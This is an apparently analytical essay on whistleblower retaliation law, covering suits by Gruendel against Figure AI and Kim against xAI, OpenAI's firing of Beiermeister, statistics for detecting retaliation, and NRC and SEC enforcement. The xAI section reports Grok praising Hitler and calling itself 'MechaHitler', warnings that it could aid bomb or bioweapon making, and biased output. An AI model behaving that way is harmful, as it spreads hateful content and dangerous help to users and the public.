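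Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing. Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved Gruendel's first safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Another executive allegedly said that Adcock "would shoot us" if they followed Gruendel's safety rules.

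Early in 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. Adcock's safety meetings with Gruendel went from weekly to every two weeks, then monthly, then quarterly, according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*.

In July Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He measured impacts at twenty times the threshold of pain and estimated the force at more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. He wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury" and got no answer. He then told Edelberg that Figure needed to move staff away from the robots immediately. In one malfunction, a robot standing beside an employee punched a refrigerator and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

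Gruendel also pressed for an emergency stop button. He says Figure went along with this for a while and then largely dropped it. In August he discovered that the robot had lost a safety feature because Edelberg didn't like how it looked.

Gruendel had presented a safety plan to prospective investors, and he says it helped persuade them to invest. Edelberg allegedly gutted the plan, and in a separate warning Gruendel told the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

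Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG. He sued on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He is seeking lost pay, other compensation and punitive damages, and has asked for a jury trial.

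### A raise, then two reasons for firing him

*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Figure told Gruendel it was letting him go because of a "change in business direction". After he sued, a spokesperson said Figure had dismissed him for "poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods" that the company would discredit in court.

Both reasons could be true, since managers often give a vague reason to soften bad news. But a change of explanation usually helps the employee. The day after the impact tests, Figure's vice president of growth told Gruendel that he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". The same executive fired him less than ten weeks later. Figure will also have to explain the raise and the praise if it claims that it would have fired him anyway.

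Figure can also cite the raise as evidence that Gruendel's warnings didn't bother it much. By July he had been complaining for months, and the company had still approved one of his plans and increased his pay. He would reply that his warnings became more urgent after the tests, and that his authority began to shrink in mid-August. On balance the raise seems to help him more. It is weak evidence of how executives reacted to what he wrote in August, while a performance problem serious enough to get him fired would normally take more than a few weeks to appear.

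Gruendel also relies on section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, which, as DDG explains, presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. He was dismissed on 2 September, so the presumption covers anything he reported from 4 June onwards, including the impact tests. Figure can rebut it by giving evidence of another reason for the dismissal.

Causation is still the weakest part of Gruendel's case. The vice president of growth told him he was dismissed, but his sharpest warnings went to Adcock and Edelberg. He will need evidence that one of them made or influenced the decision, such as a message from Adcock complaining about him. Meta has relied on a similar gap in its defence against Baig.

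### How to plead a danger as a violation

A lawyer who brings a case like this has to list the warnings her client gave, and to whom, and find for each one a law that the company would be breaking if the warning was correct. She then has to argue that her client had reasonable cause to believe, at the time, that the information revealed a violation. The client usually doesn't need to have named the law when he spoke up, but the company will say that his lawyer only thought of that law after the firing.

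Gruendel gave three kinds of warning, and they fare differently under this method:

- **Danger to staff.** California employers have to provide a safe workplace. A report that a robot can break an employee's skull, and that the company has dropped its emergency stop, fits that duty closely. He doesn't need a rule written for humanoid robots, and he doesn't have to wait until someone gets hurt.
- **The investors' safety plan.** Misleading people to get them to buy shares is illegal even when the company is private. Figure had no listed shares, so Gruendel could not use Sarbanes-Oxley for this report, but section 1102.5 has no such limit.
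- **Danger in the home.** Figure wasn't yet selling robots to households. A warning that a future product might injure a customer's child is a very good reason to redesign it, but it doesn't identify a law that anyone had broken.

The investor theory depends on when Figure weakened the plan, which news reports leave unclear. Landymore places the change before the July tests, while Ngo places it in the month the funding round closed. The investors may have a fraud claim if Figure already meant to abandon the plan when it took their money, but if it changed its mind afterwards, it may only have broken a promise. Gruendel doesn't have to prove fraud, but he must have had good grounds to suspect it.

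He also needs only one protected report that contributed to his dismissal, not all three, and the workplace warning is a strong candidate. It would probably have been one even if Figure's robots contained no AI.

### Kim's warnings at xAI

Kim's law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. According to the complaint, Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built the software that xAI used to collect training data, and in December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools. From then on he reported to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder.

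The complaint lists a series of warnings about Grok, xAI's chatbot:

| When | What Kim reported | Whom he told |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety after the release of an image generator | Ba; Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok might give usable help with bombs or bioweapons | Hendrycks, Ba |
| From June 2025 | Tests showed that Grok was biased | Ba |
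| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger biological-risk tests and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, a research team leader |
| August 2025 | A written report on racial discrimination by the model | The legal department, Ba and others; later Elon Musk |

Ba allegedly called AI safety "useless" and said on another occasion that "AI will kill us all anyway". On 8 July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code, but Kim says the cause was clumsy instructions meant to correct what the company saw as political bias in the model.

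Later that month he moved full-time to xAI's safety team. If his description of the job is right, the strict count of AI safety staff who have publicly sued under a whistleblower statute rises from one to two.

On Friday 12 September Kim updated Musk on the bias project. Musk said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric the company used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. That night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back but got no reply.

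xAI and SpaceX did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba had left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto, Financial Express reported. Neither article includes a response from him, and Kim did not name him as a defendant.

### Which laws Kim says he reported

Kim's main difficulty is showing a violation. The statute protects reports of actual violations, but his complaint says, more cautiously, that his reports "implicated potential violations" of several laws.

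For the weapons warnings, Kim cites a federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B). It forbids giving someone information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. His complaint describes users whose violent intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", but the statute requires actual knowledge. If a user tells Grok that he wants to blow up a courthouse and Grok explains how, it is far from clear that xAI knows his intention, because its employees may never read the conversation. Kim's warnings were also about what Grok might do, and the complaint doesn't mention a case in which it had helped an attacker.

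For the bias warnings, he cites section 11549.63 of California's Government Code. The passage he quotes says that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, and that AI needs guardrails against risks that include bioterrorism and bias. That matches his warnings almost word for word, but it states a principle and doesn't require private companies to do anything. Biased output can lead to illegal discrimination, for example when a landlord uses the model to choose tenants, but then the landlord may be the one breaking the law.

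The last laws Kim cites concern consumers. California bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Kim says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. This seems to be his best theory, and it resembles Chatterjee's. But the complaint doesn't quote any advertisement that promised an unbiased chatbot. The nearest thing is xAI's description of its model as "truth-seeking", which a judge might well treat as puffery. The complaint also doesn't clearly say that Kim told anyone at xAI that the company was deceiving its customers.

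Kim's lawyers have a reasonable answer to this. The question is whether an engineer in his position could reasonably have thought he was reporting something illegal, and many sensible people would assume that a company can't legally sell a product that teaches strangers to make anthrax. A judge might accept that argument, or might require the belief to have a basis in actual law. Kim would be in a much better position now if he had written to the legal department in January that Grok's bomb-making answers might violate the explosives statute.

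Kim also claims that the firing violated public policy, but that claim relies mostly on the same statutes, so it has largely the same problem.

### The alleged attempt to avoid EU testing

Kim alleges that around August 2025, when xAI was releasing a model called Grok Code 1, Ba misrepresented aspects of it to avoid tests that EU law required. According to Kim, Ba indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly, and Musk had to intervene. The alleged avoidance of testing sounds more like lawbreaking than anything else Kim describes, but it plays almost no part in his legal claims.

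The complaint doesn't include this episode among the reports for which xAI allegedly retaliated, and it cites no EU rule among the laws violated. Perhaps Kim never reported the episode himself, as the complaint doesn't allege that he did. The reason may also be that section 1102.5 refers to violations of state and federal statutes and of local, state or federal rules, so a breach of EU law may not count. An engineer in Palo Alto who discovers that her company has deceived European regulators would therefore be wise to ask whether it has also broken an American law, for instance by making the same false statement to American customers.

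The episode could still help Kim as evidence of motive. A jury that believes Ba was willing to mislead a regulator to release a model may more readily believe he would fire someone who was about to recommend more testing.

### Why Ba fired Kim

Kim's case on causation looks stronger than Gruendel's. Ba, who had received the written report on discrimination, fired Kim three days after Kim's meeting with Musk and shortly before the planned demonstration. The reason Ba gave referred to the safety project. The 90-day presumption reaches back to 17 June, so it also covers the reports from July onwards, but not the warning of January 2025.

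xAI might say that Ba fired Kim for going over his head and making him look incompetent. Whether this would work depends on what embarrassed Ba. If it was Kim's findings about Grok's bias, then the report contributed to the firing. If it was Musk's question about rubrics, xAI could argue that the two men had an ordinary falling-out.

Kim alleges that Ba kept changing his explanation. The allegation is based partly on Kim's memory of the meeting and partly on a later conversation between Ba and Hendrycks, which Hendrycks described to Kim by phone, so Hendrycks would probably have to testify. xAI's lawyers would certainly point out to a jury that Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president about a week before the suit.

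Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. This would give Ba a second motive, but it needn't weaken the retaliation claim under the contributing-factor test. It would also be odd for xAI to cite saving money on equity as its legitimate reason for firing him.

| | Gruendel v. Figure AI | Kim v. xAI and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 21 November 2025, federal court | 9 June 2026, California state court |
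| Dismissed | 2 September 2025 | 15 September 2025 |
| Who was in danger | Mainly colleagues | Mainly the public |
| Strongest legal theory | Unsafe workplace | Misleading consumers |
| Employer's answer | Poor performance | None at the time of filing |
| Weakest link | Whether the warnings caused the firing | Whether he reported a violation |

### Where the two cases stand

Most news reports on the two suits date from the days after filing. The current status of each is unconfirmed, including any motion to dismiss, counterclaim, arbitration demand, trial date or settlement.

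Figure should have filed at least a first response by the spring of 2026, and xAI by that autumn, unless the parties agreed to a delay or ended the case early. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 if it waives formal delivery. In California's courts it has 30. Anyone can look up Gruendel's file through the federal courts' online records service, and Kim's in Santa Clara County under case number 26CV495445.

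The first thing to check is whether either man signed an arbitration agreement when he joined. Both rely entirely on state law, so neither has the protection from forced arbitration that comes with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If either signed, his employer could ask the judge to enforce the agreement. The court would then usually pause the lawsuit, and the public might never learn what Adcock or Ba said under questioning.

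### Why SB 53 came too late

SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, took effect on 1 January 2026, four months after Figure fired Gruendel and three and a half months after xAI fired Kim. Kim sued after that date, but his complaint doesn't rely on the law. New California statutes generally apply only to conduct after they take effect, unless the legislature says otherwise.

SB 53 would not have helped Gruendel even if it had taken effect earlier. A robot fracturing a colleague's skull would be a terrible accident, but the law covers larger catastrophes and is aimed at companies that train the most powerful AI models.

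SB 53 could have helped Kim a great deal. His bioweapons warnings are close to what the legislature had in mind, and he could have argued that Grok was dangerous without fitting his warnings into an explosives statute. But the law would have added no protection for his discrimination report, the one he put in writing and was working on when Ba fired him. It also protects only employees whose job involves managing the most serious risks. In January 2025 Kim was running research tools, so even his first bioweapons warning might not have qualified.

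### What SpaceX's stock listing changes

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June, within days of Kim's suit. Sarbanes-Oxley now covers xAI's staff as well as SpaceX's, assuming SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts. This doesn't help Kim, because xAI was private when it fired him. Even if the law had applied, his 180 days to file would have run out on 14 March 2026.

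An xAI engineer who reports shareholder fraud today has federal protection that Kim lacked, but the law would still not cover most of Kim's own warnings. Regardless of who owns xAI, telling Ba that Grok might help someone make anthrax is not a report of shareholder fraud.

The EU allegation is more promising. If SpaceX told investors that its models complied with European rules, and an engineer knew that a manager had lied to avoid the required tests, she could report that the company was misleading its shareholders. Baig's experience suggests she should mention the shareholders explicitly. SpaceX could reply that investors in a company that mostly launches rockets and satellites wouldn't care much about one coding model. That argument weakens as xAI becomes a larger part of the business, or if the possible fine is large.

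Listing also puts a public price on employees' shares. A dismissed engineer can then show a court fairly precisely what she lost, which was much harder when nobody outside the company could buy the stock. Engineers who still work there can use the same price to calculate the value of the unvested stock they would risk by complaining.

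## A disputed dismissal at OpenAI: judging retaliation without a lawsuit

Gruendel and Kim set out their accounts in court papers that anyone can read, but when OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister in early January 2026, the public got only a few sentences from each side. She was vice president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules on how people may use OpenAI's products. Founders Fund, the venture-capital firm where she is now a partner, describes her OpenAI job as "leading AI safety work".

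She had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting that would let adults generate erotica and have sexual conversations. Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from a February Wall Street Journal report that relied partly on unnamed sources. According to sofokleous10.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek news site's account of that report, she doubted that OpenAI could block child-exploitation content or keep minors away from the erotica. She also worried that users would become more emotionally attached to AI personas.

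OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the Journal, as quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and that she had made valuable contributions.

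No lawsuit, agency complaint or settlement by Beiermeister is publicly known. We can infer little from this, because a private settlement might leave no public record and she may still have time to sue. Employees in California generally have three years to bring a claim under section 1102.5, which would give her until January 2029.

### What an outsider could weigh

Without a lawsuit, an outsider has to rely on circumstantial evidence. They can weigh each fact by how much more likely it would be if the company had retaliated than if it hadn't.

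Most people notice the timing first. Sam Altman announced adult mode in October 2025, with release planned for that December, and OpenAI fired Beiermeister less than three months after the announcement. Futurism ran Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* under the line "This is shady." California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would go back to early October, so it would cover any legally protected complaint she made after the announcement.

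But objecting to risky products was part of Beiermeister's job. If she opposed something most months, a firing on almost any date would have come soon after an objection. The same is true of most AI safety staff, so a firing soon after an objection is weaker evidence of retaliation in their case than in the case of an accountant who complains once in ten years.

The date of the male colleague's complaint would be more useful, but news reports don't give it. If he complained before she opposed adult mode, he can't have been responding to her opposition, although OpenAI could still have used his complaint as an excuse to fire her. If he complained afterwards, he may have been responding to her opposition, or the timing may be a coincidence. The reports also don't explain why she took a leave of absence before OpenAI fired her. Some companies put people on leave during an investigation, but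 people also take leave for reasons unrelated to work.

Good appraisals would help Beiermeister less than they help Gruendel. Figure says it fired him for poor performance, which his raise seems to contradict. OpenAI accuses her of misconduct, and someone can be very good at her job and still discriminate against a colleague. Her appraisals would matter more if they covered how she treated colleagues, or if they suddenly got worse after she spoke up. Even a sudden drop can have an innocent explanation, such as a new manager with higher standards.

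Comparing her treatment with that of other people who opposed adult mode could help show whether her dismissal was retaliation. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's well-being advisory board had unanimously opposed the plan and that employees had also raised concerns. If employees who objected as strongly as she did kept their jobs, that would count in OpenAI's favour. It wouldn't settle the question, since a company that wanted to silence dissent might dismiss only the most senior critic.

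The other comparison is with people whom colleagues had accused of discrimination. Suppose OpenAI had warned three other managers for similar conduct and fired only Beiermeister. That would look like retaliation, but her alleged conduct might have been worse, or OpenAI might have held a vice president to a higher standard. OpenAI hasn't published the information needed for either comparison.

As far as is known, OpenAI hasn't changed its explanation, whereas Figure gave two different reasons for firing Gruendel. OpenAI's consistency is slightly reassuring, but a company with good lawyers would keep to one reason whether or not it was true. A changed explanation can also be innocent, if the manager was only softening bad news at first.

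Finally, for the firing to be retaliation, the people who decided on it had to know that she had objected. They probably did, given her seniority and the attention adult mode was getting. But this proves very little, because executives who had no wish to punish her would have known for the same reasons. Knowledge would be much stronger evidence if an employee had reported a problem in confidence and her manager had started treating her badly the week he found out.

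OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely in March 2026, after delaying it twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age checks had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate held for all those users, the checks would have let through about 12 million minors. Beiermeister's worry about minors was well founded. But she could have been right about adult mode and still have discriminated against a colleague, and OpenAI could have fired her for raising that worry or for discrimination.

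The public facts fit both accounts. The colleague's complaint, any investigation file, and the messages between the people who made the decision are most likely to show which account is right. A court could order OpenAI to hand these over, but outsiders can't.

### Forty reporters and six departures

Retaliation is easier to detect across a workforce than in a single case. A company might have a plausible reason for each dismissal, but if people who report problems keep losing their jobs, the pattern needs explaining.

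Suppose 40 employees at an AI company reported a safety concern, and 6 of them (15%) left within a year of reporting. Among other staff, 5% left in a year. If reporting made no difference, we would expect 2 of the 40 to leave.

Suppose each of the 40 reporters has an independent 5% chance of leaving. The chance that exactly k of them leave is C(40, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40−k), where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 40. The chances for 0 to 5 departures add up to 98.6%, so 6 or more would happen by luck about 1.4% of the time.

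The 1.4% is the chance that a company that doesn't retaliate would still have 6 or more departures, not the chance that this company is innocent. Suppose that one company in ten retaliates, and that retaliation raises the departure rate among reporters to 15%. Out of 1,000 companies with 40 reporters each, 100 would retaliate, and about 57 of those would have 6 or more departures. Of the 900 that didn't retaliate, about 12 would have 6 or more by chance. Nearly one in five of the companies with 6 or more departures would therefore be innocent. The test would also miss about 43 of the 100 companies that retaliated, so having fewer than 6 departures doesn't show that a company is innocent.

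The result also depends heavily on one or two people. If one of the 6 left because her husband got a job in another city, the other 5 departures would be much less remarkable, since 5 or more people would leave by chance about 4.8% of the time. The chance of 4 or more leaving is 14%. And if someone checks 20 companies where nobody retaliates, there is about a 24% chance that at least one will have 6 or more departures.

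A larger problem is that employees who report concerns may have different jobs from those who don't. Safety researchers get offers from rival labs and nonprofits, while someone in payroll probably doesn't. If 10% of safety researchers leave each year whether or not they report anything, we'd expect 4 out of 40 to leave in a year, and there would be about a 21% chance of 6 or more leaving.

Some of the reporters may also have been on bad terms with the company before they reported. An engineer who already distrusts her managers is more likely to report them and more likely to quit. Someone who has decided to leave has less to lose by speaking up, and someone who expects to be fired may file a report hoping it will protect her. In all these cases, reporters would leave more often than their colleagues even if no manager retaliated.

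One way to check for this is to compare reporters whose managers knew they had reported with those whose managers didn't. A manager can't deliberately punish someone for a report without knowing who made it. If distrust explains the departures, both groups should leave about equally often. If those whose managers knew leave much more often, retaliation becomes a better explanation. The comparison is imperfect because people who give their names may be angrier or reporting something more serious. With only 40 reporters, each group would also be very small.

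To judge retaliation properly, an auditor would need the date of each report, and who learned of it and when. She would also need everyone's team, seniority, length of service and performance ratings from before the report, to compare each reporter with similar colleagues. Pay, promotions and equity matter too, because a company can punish employees without making them leave. For those who left, she would want the stated reason and whether they signed an agreement, since the records may list someone the company pushed out as having resigned.

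Most of this information is already in a company's personnel system. The hard part is linking it to the reports without letting managers see who made them.

### Famous whistleblowers and ordinary ones

Since AI companies don't publish such records, the best available figures come from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers they studied in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* had suffered retaliation. To help governments design an office that would take tips about AI, they drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on most of them, using interviews, news articles and academic work to fill in 58 fields for each.

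The figure is a range because some cases were unclear. At least 17 of the 30 had suffered retaliation, which is 57%, and counting another 3 unclear cases gives 67%. The other figures work in the same way:

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
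| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

These ranges account for missing information but not for sampling error, which is large with 30 cases. Even if the lists were representative of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 37% to 83%, at the 95% confidence level.

The lists don't represent all whistleblowers, because they contain famous people, and suffering retaliation can help make someone famous. An engineer who reports a fault that a manager then fixes is less likely to become famous. Suppose 200 of 1,000 whistleblowers suffer retaliation. If 10% of those 200 become famous but only 2% of the other 800 do, there will be 20 famous whistleblowers who suffered retaliation and 16 who didn't. A researcher who studied only the famous ones would find a retaliation rate of 56%, when the real rate was 20%.

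Anonymity probably pushes the figure in the same direction. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in the sample tried to stay anonymous, and it's harder to punish someone you can't identify. But the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it leaves out those whose employers got rid of them before their warnings had any effect, and who may well have been treated worse. I can't put a number on either effect, but fame seems likely to be the stronger one.

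Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous cases. They point out that some of their other findings, such as whistleblowers' tendency to turn to outside bodies over time, match research without that bias. This is a reasonable defence of those findings, but it doesn't support the retaliation figure, which they don't compare with such research.

They also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Some people may therefore leave after reporting a problem because the experience made them ill, even if nobody punished them. Such people would be among the 6 departures in the invented company.

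A broad workplace survey does not rely on famous cases, because it asks ordinary employees whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it and whether they suffered for it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, has run such surveys for many years. In 2013 about 21% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, and in 2020 79% said so.

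Employers probably didn't become almost four times as vindictive in seven years. Changes in the questions, or in who answered them, may account for much of the increase. Nobody checks the answers, so an employee who missed a promotion for another reason may sincerely blame her report. Surveys also count reports about things like padded expenses, and an employer has less reason to punish those reports than one that could cost it billions.

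Retaliation is therefore common in both the famous cases and the surveys, but neither gives a rate that we could apply to AI safety staff. We also can't use them to determine whether OpenAI retaliated against Beiermeister. Even if 60% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, she might be among the other 40%, and OpenAI denies that her objections played any part in her dismissal.

### What outside raters can see

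Several organisations rate AI companies on safety, and some of them look at how easily staff can raise concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, some of which cover risk culture and independent oversight. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

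The median company scored 20% on risk governance, the part that covers culture and oversight. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve got zero for involving internal auditors, and most got zero for having an executive in charge of risk. If nobody independent is responsible for risk, an employee with a concern may have to report it to the people who want to launch the product.

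Ratings like these can show that a company has no reporting policy or keeps its policy secret. They can also show whether a policy bans retaliation and lets staff bypass their manager, and when a company has weakened its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had done this without a clear justification.

But raters mostly see what companies write down. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that their scores measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. Reading OpenAI's public whistleblowing policy in January 2026 would not have helped anyone learn why the company fired Beiermeister. A policy also can't help employees who have never heard of it, and many in AIWI's survey hadn't.

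A low number of complaints is just as hard to interpret. If a company receives three reports in a year, its staff may have had little to complain about, or they may have been too frightened to speak. A company that starts protecting its staff properly may receive more reports at first, so a rater who treats complaints as a bad sign would give it a lower score for improving.

Anonymous staff surveys would give a more accurate picture, especially if raters asked the same questions each year and published how many people answered. The surveys would still miss some of the people who know most, because former employees are hard to reach and may have signed agreements that discourage them from answering.

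Raters could also ask each company how many people reported a concern and how many of them were still there a year later. No company would need to name anyone, but if only three people had reported a concern, their colleagues might guess who they were. Combining figures from several companies would reduce that risk and make luck a much less likely explanation for the departures. If five companies each had 40 people who reported concerns, and 6 of the 40 left within a year, the chance of so many leaving by luck would be less than one in a million. The raters would still have to show that, before reporting anything, these 200 people had been no more likely to leave than their colleagues.

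## How regulators check for retaliation after a private settlement

An outside rater can only ask a company what happened to people who reported a concern. Three American agencies can investigate directly, sometimes after the employee has settled and agreed to keep quiet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, can investigate a dismissal or interview colleagues who still work at the plant. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can fine a company over the wording of its agreements, and the Labor Department can refuse to approve a settlement that would keep an employee from talking to the government.

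### The nuclear industry's rule

The NRC's employee-protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars nuclear licence holders, applicants and their contractors from punishing an employee for protected activity such as reporting a safety problem. Under the rule, punishment includes dismissal and any other action that affects pay or working conditions.

A worker who wants her job or lost wages back has to file a claim with the Labor Department under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces its rule against retaliation separately, so it can still pursue the company after she settles her claim.

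However, if the two sides settle through the NRC's early mediation programme before its investigators start work, the agency normally checks the agreement for terms that would silence the worker but does not investigate the alleged retaliation.

The NRC's *10 CFR 50.7* (2011) also bars employment agreements, including those that settle a section 211 claim, from containing any term that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. The NRC has the same ban for new reactors. The ban covers reports to the agency or the employer about potential violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". That last phrase helps an engineer who has found a danger that breaks no rule, a situation in which most American laws don't protect AI safety staff.

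A worker named Macktal brought a retaliation claim against the contractor Brown & Root, settled it in 1986 and then tried to back out. In 1989 the Secretary of Labor held him to the deal but struck out a paragraph restricting what he could tell government agencies. A later Secretary rejected the whole settlement in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Disapproving Settlement and Remanding Case* (1993). Macktal kept the money and could still go to court, according to the press report *Labor Secretary Rejects Settlement Requiring Whistleblowers to Keep Mum* (1993). His lawyer called this a first in labour law.

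Brown & Root paid for a settlement and still had to defend the claim, which gives employers a strong reason to leave out terms that try to silence someone. In Britain, however, section 43J cancels only those terms, so the employer keeps the rest of the agreement.

### The chilling-effect letter at Watts Bar

The NRC can also check whether employees are afraid to raise concerns, without deciding whether anyone suffered retaliation. It expects every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to take concerns to their managers and to the NRC. If it concludes that a plant lacks one, it can send the company a public notice called a chilling-effect letter.

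In March 2016 it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, about its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. TVA had been in trouble over similar issues before. In December 2009 the NRC had ordered it to start reviewing planned dismissals and other punishments at its nuclear plants within 90 days. Each review had to check whether the action would comply with the employee-protection rules and whether it might frighten colleagues out of speaking up.

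The NRC began looking into Watts Bar's operations department in late 2015. In January 2016, TVA's inspector general received a complaint about a hostile environment there and told the NRC what it learned. The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (23 March 2016) concluded that operators feared retaliation and doubted that managers would deal with their concerns. The NRC also had information that people outside the control room had exerted undue influence over the licensed operators. Managers had not fully acted on signs of trouble picked up by TVA's own reporting channels. The NRC had found no serious safety violation.

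The NRC asked TVA for a plan within 30 days. It wanted people independent of the department to assess the problem, and it asked whether the 2009 order was working and how TVA would measure any improvement. It also asked TVA to tell the workforce about the letter promptly, so operators who had spoken to inspectors would learn that the NRC had taken them seriously.

TVA acknowledged in April 2016 that the work environment was inconsistent with its values. The NRC followed up that autumn during an inspection it carries out every two years, described in *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016). Its inspectors reviewed the plant's programmes for raising concerns and interviewed staff about whether the programmes worked, according to a later NRC letter (2017). They found that TVA had failed to properly carry out the reviews required by the 2009 order from November 2014 to August 2016, according to an NRC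 press release (2017). TVA had written a procedure for these reviews, though, as Lochbaum noted in *Tennessee Valley Authority’s Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* (2017), on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

In April 2017, almost 13 months after the letter, TVA's inspector general reported that the plant still lacked a proper safety culture, according to Lochbaum's *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (2017). The NRC and TVA then reached their own settlement. After mediation in June, TVA accepted a new order with a long list of corrective actions, and in return the NRC issued no violation or fine, according to *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order*. The Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* shows that TVA officials were still briefing the NRC on their progress in October 2018.

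A private settlement can't easily stop a regulator from checking for retaliation. A company can pay one operator to keep quiet, but her colleagues may have seen what happened to her and can still tell an inspector.

Interviews probably can't show why a manager fired an employee, and a department that simply dislikes its boss may give similar answers to one that fears retaliation. Reassuring interviews are also weaker evidence than alarming ones, because people who are afraid of their managers may be afraid to talk to an inspector too. The process is slow and took up the time of inspectors, mediators and TVA's managers for more than two years. The 2009 order had not prevented the problem.

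### When the NRC tried to prove retaliation

The NRC's Office of Investigations can also investigate a single dismissal while the worker pursues her own claim. In a 1990s case about a TVA employee named Jocher, the NRC considered both the Labor Department's decision and its own investigators' findings before it proposed a fine.

In a later TVA case, in August 2020, NRC staff announced a $606,942 fine against TVA and barred a senior TVA executive from NRC-licensed work for five years. According to the NRC (2020), two former employees had suffered adverse actions after raising concerns about a chilled work environment. The NRC's order, *In the Matter of Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (2020), listed four violations and stated that TVA had investigated one of the two employees and put that person on leave in May 2018, partly because of protected activity.

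TVA denied retaliating and asked for a hearing. In February 2021 the NRC staff withdrew its findings of deliberate misconduct on three of the four violations, along with related actions against two individuals. On 3 November the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears such disputes within the NRC, ruled for TVA on three violations and part of the fourth without a full hearing. Five days later the staff dropped the rest of the case, including the fine (*Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*, NRC, 2021).

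By then more than three years had passed since the events at issue. The NRC had completed two investigations and spent a year in litigation, and no violation was upheld. So even an agency with its own investigators can struggle to establish why a manager acted. A company that settles with an employee for fear of an official finding may overestimate how often such findings are upheld.

### How the SEC penalises a clause

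The SEC reviews the contracts themselves, so it does not have to determine motive. It enforces Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding reports to the agency. The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on this rule. The rule took effect in August 2011 and supports a programme, created by Congress in 2010, that pays awards to people whose information helps the SEC.

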